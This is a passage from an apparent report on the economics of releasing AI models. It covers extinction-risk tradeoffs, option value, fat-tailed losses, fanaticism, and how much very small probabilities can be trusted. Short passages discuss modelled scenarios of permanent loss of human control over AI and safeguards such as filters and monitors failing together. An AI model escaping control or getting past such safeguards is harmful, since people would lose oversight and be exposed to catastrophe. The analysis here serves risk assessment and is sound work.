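8,000 × $14.2 million = $113.6 billion.

Under the health department's range, it would be between about $53 billion and $172 billion. At $14.2 million per death, each person's share of the cost is $14.20.

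This catastrophe is far worse than the one in the worked example, whose $10,000 billion loss corresponds to about 700,000 deaths. Covid-19 killed more people than that in the United States alone. If wide release risked human extinction instead, even a one-in-a-million chance would make it worse than holding the model back, because society's whole gain is $60 billion. Wide release would be the best option only if the risk were below about 1 in 11 million.

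Applying an American figure to the whole world is questionable. Robinson and Campbell-Lendrum helped develop a method that estimates a separate value for each country from its national income. Such values reflect what people can afford to pay, so they give a poor person's death less weight than a rich person's. Even if the world average were a tenth of the American figure, the one-in-a-million risk would cost $11.4 billion, still more than the extra $10 billion gained by choosing wide release over staged release.

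The method also works less well for large risks. Someone who would accept $14.20 to run a one-in-a-million risk of death would probably refuse $1.42 million to run a one-in-ten risk. The method also leaves out future generations and prices a one-in-a-million chance of extinction the same as 8,000 separate deaths. Governments don't always use their own figures. In January 2026 the EPA stopped counting the dollar value of lives saved when it regulates fine particles and ozone, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*.

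### Trading growth against extinction

A dollar is worth less to someone who is rich, which matters if AI could make everyone many times richer. Economists allow for this by adding up utility, a measure of wellbeing, instead of dollars. Jones (2023) used this approach in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how much extinction risk society should accept in exchange for faster growth.

In Jones's simpler model, society chooses how many years T to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries an extinction risk δ. Consumption therefore grows from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximise

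e^(−δT) × u(c),

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c every year and death has a utility of zero. The size of the population and the discount rate on the future drop out, because they multiply the gains and the losses equally. The best choice is to keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American this ratio is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and annual consumption is around $40,000. If AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and the annual extinction risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption.

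How long that takes depends on γ, Jones's measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. Consumption must then grow about 55-fold for v(c) to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ is only 5, and society should not turn the AI on at all for either value of γ.

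Curvature matters so much because, for any γ above 1, even infinite consumption gives only finite utility. Set today's consumption at 1. With γ at 2, Jones's utility function is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Today's utility is 6, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7, so someone who expected consumption to stay at today's level would accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death for infinite wealth. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year even without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

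That last figure comes from Jones's second model, in which society either adopts AI permanently, at a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

The highest acceptable risks are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
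|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Lifesaving benefits change the answer because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With his discount rate, this increases the total value of present and future years of life by a third, which alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything. The effect is stronger with a lower discount rate, which gives the future more weight. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect the death rate, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves the death rate.

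A developer can't use the 29 percent figure to justify a release. Jones compares adopting AI with never having it, while a developer decides whether to release one AI model. Patients might get most of the same cures from a staged release or a safer model a year later, so only the lives that wide release saves beyond those alternatives count in its favour. Jones also points out that his model treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that many people consider extinction worse.

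### Spending to reduce the risk

Jones's 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If s is the share of income that society spends on this, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the extinction risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000, V is about 180. Jones uses a cautious value of 0.01 for η and 1 percent for δ, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of income.

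The full calculation gives a much larger figure. Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk arriving in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only people alive today. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP.

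Nobody has measured how effectively money reduces extinction risk, so these percentages are rough. In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. If safety work can do little to reduce a model's dangers, a developer has to rely on restricting the release.

### The value of waiting

A developer may also be able to learn more before it decides. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by Claude Henry the same year studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits can still build later, but can't restore the land after building. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

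Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result. Let A be the later benefit of preserving the land and B the later benefit of building on it, both uncertain today. The value of being able to learn before choosing is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the expected value. The first term is the average result when the owner finds out which option is better and picks it. The second is the result when the owner must pick the option that looks better on average. The difference can't be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

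Suppose the risk in the worked example is 1 in 2,000. Immediate wide release has an expected value to society of 60 − 5 = $55 billion, and permanent staged release has one of about $50 billion, so wide release looks best. Now suppose the developer can start with a staged release, test the model for six months and then widen access. The delay reduces society's gain from $60 billion to $58 billion. If the tests always reveal whether the model is catastrophic, the developer will widen access only when it is safe. When it is catastrophic, access stays restricted and society nets 50 − 40 = $10 billion. The expected value of waiting is

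(1,999/2,000 × 58) + (1/2,000 × 10) = $57.98 billion,

almost $3 billion more than immediate wide release. If the tests reveal nothing, the developer widens access anyway and society gets 58 − 5 = $53 billion. The information is therefore worth nearly $5 billion and the delay costs $2 billion.

With perfect tests, immediate wide release is best only when the risk is below 1 in 4,976, instead of 1 in 996. Real tests miss some catastrophic models, but at a risk of 1 in 2,000, delaying release for testing is still worthwhile if the tests catch at least about 40 percent of them and raise no false alarms.

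Waiting is most valuable before a developer publishes a model's weights, because publication can't be undone. But delay can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending that governments can't recover but allows more permanent warming. Delaying a model can similarly lead to deaths that a drug it would have helped to find could have prevented. At $14.2 million per life, the $2 billion cost of delay in the example is equivalent to about 140 deaths.

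The OECD also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which counting the forests' benefits to the rest of the world mattered much more than the value of waiting. Similarly, in the worked example, moving from the private to the social price lowers the acceptable risk of wide release about 18-fold, from 1 in 55 to 1 in 996, while perfect tests lower it only another fivefold.

A pause can make a model safer as well as provide information. Houlden's follow-up to Jones's work, also called *The AI Dilemma*, considers a six-month pause that cuts the annual extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare by up to 3.27 percent under some assumptions about utility and discounting, and lowered it under others because people had to wait for faster growth.

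How much protection a developer gains by delaying a release for safety work depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research before catching up on development. In a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control over AI. Doing safety research first can reduce this to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. In the main calibration, 2.9 months of research with all the laboratory's computing power halves the danger. If the research were half as productive, each halving would take 5.8 months. Gan notes that nobody has measured this productivity, so a developer can't be sure how much protection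 a delay will provide.

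## When the possible harm has no upper bound

In the worked example, the largest possible loss is $10,000 billion. If there is no largest loss, the expected loss can be infinite even though every possible loss is finite, and then no finite gain can outweigh it. Economists ran into this problem when studying climate change. Philosophers have studied a more general version, in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs everything else.

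### Fat tails

Extreme values of many familiar quantities are very rare. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of height. 95 percent of American men are between 5 ft 3 and 6 ft 3, and the tallest person on record was 8 ft 11. Share prices are far more erratic. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500 index rose by 50.3 percent in its best month and fell by 26.4 percent in its worst. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve, as heights roughly do, the extremes would have been a rise of about 16 percent and a fall of about 15 percent. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly, as it does for these monthly changes.

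Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing more than $1 billion of damage, and that every tenfold increase in damage is ten times less likely. Damage between $1 billion and $10 billion then adds about $2.3 million to the expected loss. Damage between $10 billion and $100 billion adds the same amount, and so does each further tenfold band, because the larger damage offsets the lower probability. An analyst who stops counting at $10 trillion gets an expected loss of $9.2 million, and one who stops at $10,000 trillion gets $16 million. With no stopping point, the total is infinite. If every tenfold increase were 20 times less likely, each band would add half as much as the one before, and the total would be finite.

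### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have to learn about a danger from limited experience. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve of unknown spread. An analyst must estimate the spread from past observations and allow for the chance that the true spread is larger. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has fatter tails. The chance of a result six standard deviations below the average is about 1 in a billion if the analyst knows the spread, but about 1 in 15,000 if the analyst has estimated it from ten observations.

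Weitzman combined this with the assumption, which Jones shares, that extra consumption is worth less to the rich. Let C be society's future consumption, with today's set at 1. The value today of one extra guaranteed unit of future consumption is

M = β × C^(−η),

where β is a discount for the delay and η is the curvature that Jones calls γ. With η at 2, and leaving the discount aside, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption has halved and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen by 99 percent.

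If y is the logarithm of C, then M equals βe^(−ηy), and the expected value of M is the average of βe^(−ηy) over all possible values of y, weighted by probability. As consumption approaches zero, y falls towards minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. If y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the probabilities shrink faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the average is finite. Under the Student-t distribution, they shrink only in proportion to a power of y. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the average is infinite. More observations raise the power, but no finite number of them makes the average finite.

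Weitzman knew that an infinite price makes no sense in practice, so he set a floor below which consumption could not fall. He tied the floor to a version of the value of a statistical life that covers civilisation as a whole. With η at 2, the floor is about 1 percent of today's consumption if that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, and about 0.1 percent if it is 1,000 times. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of M rises without limit as the civilisation-wide value does, so a cost-benefit analysis may depend mostly on the figure chosen for that value, which nobody knows.

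An AI developer also has few relevant observations. It would learn a lot about the middle of the loss distribution from thousands of minor incidents, but very little about the worst outcomes, which contribute most to the expected loss.

### When the theorem holds

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In the simplified version in his paper *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to C^k, and a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite as long as η is less than k + 1. He estimated k from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got about 4.2 for all the disasters in his sample and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. If k is 3, η would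 have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which he considered higher than people's normal aversion to risk.

These figures are reassuring about wars and depressions, but they are weaker evidence about an AI catastrophe, because when each country in the sample suffered its disaster, most of the world could still trade with it and send aid.

Nordhaus also objected to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability that it would hit the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus added that if no policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would not affect which policy is best, however bad they were. The only part of the tail that should affect a developer's release decision is therefore the part that the decision can change.

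Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, defended the theorem against some of its critics. Several economists had pointed out that an infinite price for the first guaranteed unit of future consumption doesn't oblige society to give up everything, because once society has put a safe amount aside, the price of the next unit is finite. Millner replied that climate policy can't put anything aside with certainty, since it only makes bad outcomes less likely. Staged release of a model also only makes bad outcomes less likely, so it can't guarantee a safe amount either.

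Millner therefore worked out when welfare becomes infinitely negative under policies that only reduce the risk. Suppose the probability density of warming by T degrees falls in proportion to T^(−g), and consumption falls in proportion to T^(−d). Welfare is finite only if

g > 1 + d(η − 1).

If g and d are both 2, η must be below 1.5. With the steeper damage Weitzman estimated (d of about 6.7), η must be below 1.15. Weitzman himself set η at 2, so the problem can arise at ordinary levels of risk aversion.

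Millner accepted the objection about zero consumption. People don't pay huge sums to avoid tiny risks of death, and other plausible measures of wellbeing give finite answers even with fat tails. But he showed that society's loss can be unbounded even if each individual's is bounded, because a very small minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. In reply to his critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

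Phillips-Robins argues that human extinction sets a finite limit on the loss, but warns that the answer depends heavily on where analysts put that limit. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of extinction at $600 trillion. At that figure, wide release in the worked example would be better than staged release only if its risk of extinction were below 1 in 60,000. At $14.2 million per life, the threshold was 1 in 11 million. The choice between these two figures changes the decision only if the developer's estimate of the risk falls between the two thresholds.

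### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

A finite loss can cause similar problems if it is large enough. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V so large that V at that probability is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit must accept this. Such a person would prefer a one in a trillion chance of saving two trillion lives to saving one life for certain.

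Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates how someone could exploit a fanatic. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to return the next day with a far larger reward. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying. But the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet's contents, even though Pascal thinks there is only a tiny probability that the mugger will keep his promise.

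The same trick works with threats. If extinction is bad enough, anyone could stop the release of a model by suggesting that it might kill everyone. Phillips-Robins recalls that some scientists suggested there was a tiny chance that particle accelerators would create a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth. By this reasoning, regulators should perhaps have banned the accelerators.

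One answer to Pascal's mugging is that bigger claims deserve less belief. Suppose Pascal thinks that a promise to save N lives has a 1 in N² chance of being honest. The expected number of lives saved is then 1/N, so promising to save more lives makes the mugger's offer worse. Phillips-Robins notes that some plausible statistical models behave this way. This is a good reply to a stranger whose only evidence is his word, but it helps less with AI, where people have other reasons to expect a catastrophe. It also fails whenever the probability falls more slowly than the stakes rise, as it can in a fat-tailed distribution.

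### The trilemma

Giving up expected value would not remove the difficulty. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of getting anything, and dies that night.

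The general argument has two premises:

1. A large enough increase in a prize always makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

By the first premise, for any certain prize there is a better gamble with a slightly lower chance of success, then a better one still, and so on until the chance of success is as small as you like. By the second premise, the last gamble is better than the certain prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, and it is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. Anyone who wants to avoid it must either reject the second premise, and so give up consistent ranking, or reject the first and be timid, which means that at some point no prize is large enough to justify a slight extra risk of missing it.

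Beckstead and Thomas point out that the argument also works for losses. Suppose model A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and model B has a 1 in 1,001 chance of causing a worse one. Someone who is timid about losses must hold that, for some disaster and some pair of probabilities this close, B is at least as good as A no matter how much worse B's disaster is. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept any finite loss for certain to avoid a tiny chance of a large enough one.

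Recklessness also conflicts with the simple rule that a gamble cannot be better than every one of its possible results. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite even though every prize is finite. It seems absurd, but a reckless person who has just played would swap any prize, however large, for another go.

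### Wilkinson's defence

Most people reject fanaticism because it is counterintuitive. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, many people judged an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm to be no worse than one with no risk, so their intuitions are a poor guide to chances as small as one in a trillion.

Wilkinson admits that someone could reject the first premise of the trilemma without very serious problems for their view, so he also relies on an argument that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If value has an upper limit, and the lives of everyone who has ever lived count towards it, then the better life was in ancient Egypt, the closer the world already is to the limit and the less any further good is worth. Whether to take a gamble today could then depend on research into the ancient Egyptians, whom nobody can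 now help or harm. Wilkinson defends this argument against more recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

People who are unsure whether fanaticism is true may still have to act on it. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides their belief among several moral theories and ranks options by a weighted sum of the values those theories assign. If even one theory puts no limit on value, the sum has no limit either, however little weight that theory gets. They take this partly as a reason to doubt this way of handling moral uncertainty.

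These arguments make fanaticism harder to deny, but its consequences are still troubling. A developer that accepted it would base every release decision on the most extreme scenario anyone could describe, as long as the scenario was not strictly impossible.

### Putting a limit on value

A bounded utility function removes the infinities. Each further increase in a gain or loss eventually counts for less, and the total never passes a fixed limit. Jones's calculations of acceptable extinction risk already had such a limit, because he gave death a utility of zero.

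Putting a limit on badness causes problems near the limit, where further deaths add little. Suppose the badness of x billion deaths is 100x/(x + 1), which never exceeds 100. A billion deaths score 50, and the death of all 8 billion people scores about 89. Someone who used this scale would prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction to a 1 in 500 chance of a billion deaths, even though the chance of extinction carries four times as many expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible, because a further year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

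A much higher limit on badness would avoid this result, because badness would then rise almost in proportion to deaths until everyone was dead. But a higher limit would also give more weight to tiny chances of harm near that limit, which the limit was meant to prevent.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Some public bodies do so. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round some small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

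Two philosophers have recently defended versions of this idea. Nicholas Smith argues that people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any reasonable rule must allow them a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson objects that the margin would need its own margin, and so on until people could ignore everything. Smith's preferred version also sets the cut-off below the least likely outcome whenever the number of outcomes is finite, so it doesn't rule out fanaticism. Bradley Monton argues that maximising expected value pays off on average over a great many gambles, but people live only once and can't take enough long shots in that time for one to succeed.

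A cut-off also makes the decision depend on how the developer describes the danger. Suppose it ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, and its model has a 1 in 5,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic. If the developer lists ten pathogens separately, each with a chance of 1 in 50,000, it can ignore all ten. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ranking all outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. But their version still gives strange results near the cut-off, where a chance of extinction just below it counts for less than a chance of a minor loss just above it.

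The developer could also accept a large risk in small steps. Suppose it can save $1 million by dropping any one of ten safeguards, and dropping each adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of the $10,000 billion catastrophe. It would refuse to drop all ten at once, but it would drop them one at a time because each step falls below its cut-off. By the end it would have saved $10 million and accepted a risk of about 1 in 2,000, with an expected cost to society of $5 billion.

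### Two hundred releases

A series of releases creates the same problem. If each release has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 200 releases each carry an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2 percent. A developer that ignored the risk of each release because it was small would leave this combined risk out of all its decisions.

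| Risk of each release | 10 releases | 200 releases | 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 18.1% | 63.2% |

The figures are lower if the releases share the same weaknesses. At the extreme, if either all 200 models are catastrophic or none is, the combined risk is still 1 in 10,000. If the releases are similar but don't share all their weaknesses, the risk is somewhere in between.

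Expected value handles the series correctly because it assigns each release a cost of $1 billion, however many there are. A developer that prefers a cut-off could apply it to the whole series rather than to each release. To keep the combined risk of 200 releases below 1 in 10,000, each would need a risk below about 1 in 2 million. But it isn't obvious which releases to count. The developer could count its own releases this year, all its releases ever, or those of the whole industry, and each choice gives a different limit per release.

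Repetition also weakens Monton's argument. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so long shots that would never succeed in one life can succeed across all their lives. The same holds for harm. One developer may never see a 1 in 10,000 risk come true, but if every developer ignores such risks, one probably will. Unlike ordinary losses, extinction would end the series and leave no later successes to make up for it.

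### When every option risks an infinite loss

Suppose extinction counts as an infinite loss. If withholding the model were perfectly safe, expected value would still give a clear answer, because any chance of extinction would rule out a release. But withholding it is also risky, since the developer's own staff might lose control of the model, or the world might face an engineered pandemic without it. If both options carry some chance of extinction, both have an expected value of minus infinity, so expected value can't rank them, even if one is a thousand times more likely to cause extinction.

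An obvious remedy is to choose the option with the lower probability of extinction. Beckstead and Thomas's argument about infinite gains also supports this rule for losses. Suppose wide release causes extinction in every situation where holding back would, and in some others. Where both cause extinction, the two options are equally bad. In all other situations, holding back leads only to finite losses, while wide release carries some chance of an infinite one. Holding back is therefore better overall.

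Giving extinction a finite cost and then raising it without limit also leads to the same rule. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 with wide release and 1 in 100,000 with holding back, and that wide release gains society $60 billion. Holding back is then better whenever extinction costs more than about $667 trillion. Millner does something similar for climate policies that all have infinitely bad expected results. He finds that if any of them counts as best, it is the one that spends everything on cutting emissions.

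The problem with treating extinction as infinitely bad is that finite benefits then count only when the probabilities of extinction are exactly equal. A developer would have to withhold a cure for cancer to lower the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly all its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. It has to keep looking while any chance of success remains, even as it grows more certain that no such way exists.

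They suggest that the rule might do less damage in practice, because whatever best protects humanity's long-term survival is probably good by finite standards too. That may be true of broad aims such as preventing pandemics. It is less likely to hold for a single release, where the safest option may mean giving up large and fairly certain benefits.

The rule is most useful when the probabilities differ widely, as 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 do. If staged release had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction and holding back had a 1 in 101,000 chance, the developer would have to hold the model back under the rule and give up $50 billion of benefits. The two risks differ by about 1 in 10 million, far too little for any test of the model to detect.

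## How far a very small probability can be trusted

The worked example uses a risk of 1 in 10,000, but developers can't establish that figure from past releases. If they had released 30,000 similar models without a catastrophe, they could be 95 percent confident that the risk of each was below about 1 in 10,000. They have released far fewer, and each new model differs from the last.

Scientists can sometimes estimate the chance of a disaster that nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often a much larger one should occur. Nobody has a comparable theory linking small AI accidents to large ones. A developer's estimate therefore has to rest on a chain of reasoning about its tests, its safeguards and its likely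 users, and that reasoning may be wrong.

### When the safety argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The total probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report concludes that the risk is 1 in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

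P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000.

That total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If a refined calculation put the report's figure at 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

The correction is proportionally smaller when the original estimate is larger. With the same chances of a flaw and of catastrophe, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would rise by about 1 percent. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic for a new kind of technology. Suppose a developer's safety case supports a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 but has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed. In the worked example, wide release is best for society only if the risk of catastrophe, if the safety case is flawed, is below about 1 in 100. If that risk is 1 in 50, the total risk is about 1 in 500 and staged release is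 better.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. These rates are only a loose guide to safety cases. Ord and colleagues also warn that analysts tend to reach the answer they want, and a developer usually wants to release its product.

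"Probing the Improbable" suggests checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. An analyst who is 99 percent sure of each part should be only about 97 percent sure of the whole argument.

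A flaw in the argument behind an estimate of 1 in a billion could mean that the true risk is lower or higher, but the risk has very little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no argument is ever certain. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, for example, so not dropping it seems equally dangerous. Independent arguments also make a very small estimate easier to trust. If two unrelated arguments for safety each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000.

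### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the possibility that particle accelerators might create strangelets or black holes. In 1999, physicists calculated that the risk of a strangelet disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York was below 2 in a billion per year. They started from how often cosmic rays collide in open space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, newly forming stars would absorb some of them and explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how likely a disaster could be. The calculation took about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

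The collider had been running for five years on a faulty safety argument when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw in 2005. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so they would see much the same evidence of safety even in a universe where such disasters happened. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate of the risk was below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

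Physicists made a stronger case that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was safe by backing up one argument with two more, each covering a possible failure of the one before. Black holes made there should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and charged black holes from cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. If they also lost their charge, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

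Ord and colleagues admired this approach but thought it left too much unexamined. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, with 6.5 billion people at risk. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the black hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. The chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger. The collider has since operated safely for years, but that would be likely whether the risk was 10^−40 or one in a million.

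### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

AI researchers have no calculation like the physicists' to check, so many published estimates come from asking people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each AI risk they knew about. The worst level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of causing harm at this level by 2030 if current practices continued, and 12 percent if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions.

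The method assumes that people who know a subject can also estimate the probabilities of related disasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The $100 billion loss threshold is also low for present purposes, at one hundredth of the loss in the worked example.

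Forecasting tournaments reward accurate predictions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to make forecasts and try to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

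By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had assigned probabilities of 21 to 44 percent to the actual results on three tests of language models, while superforecasters had assigned 7 to 20 percent. This is a reason to doubt low risk estimates that depended on slow progress, but it doesn't show how dangerous the faster progress is.

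In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its newer panel for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, first assuming slow progress and then rapid progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert's answer for 2030 was 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress.

### Fault trees and scenarios

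Engineers estimate the probability of a disaster from the probabilities of the smaller failures that could lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and follows what might happen next. The analyst multiplies probabilities where several failures must occur together and, if the probabilities are small, adds them where any one failure would be enough.

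Suppose someone is certain to try to use a model for a catastrophic attack, and the attack succeeds only if a filter and a monitoring system both fail. If each fails 1 time in 100, independently of the other, the risk is 1 in 10,000. But if half of the attempts that get past the filter also get past the monitoring system, the risk is 1 in 200, which is high enough to make staged release better than wide release in the worked example.

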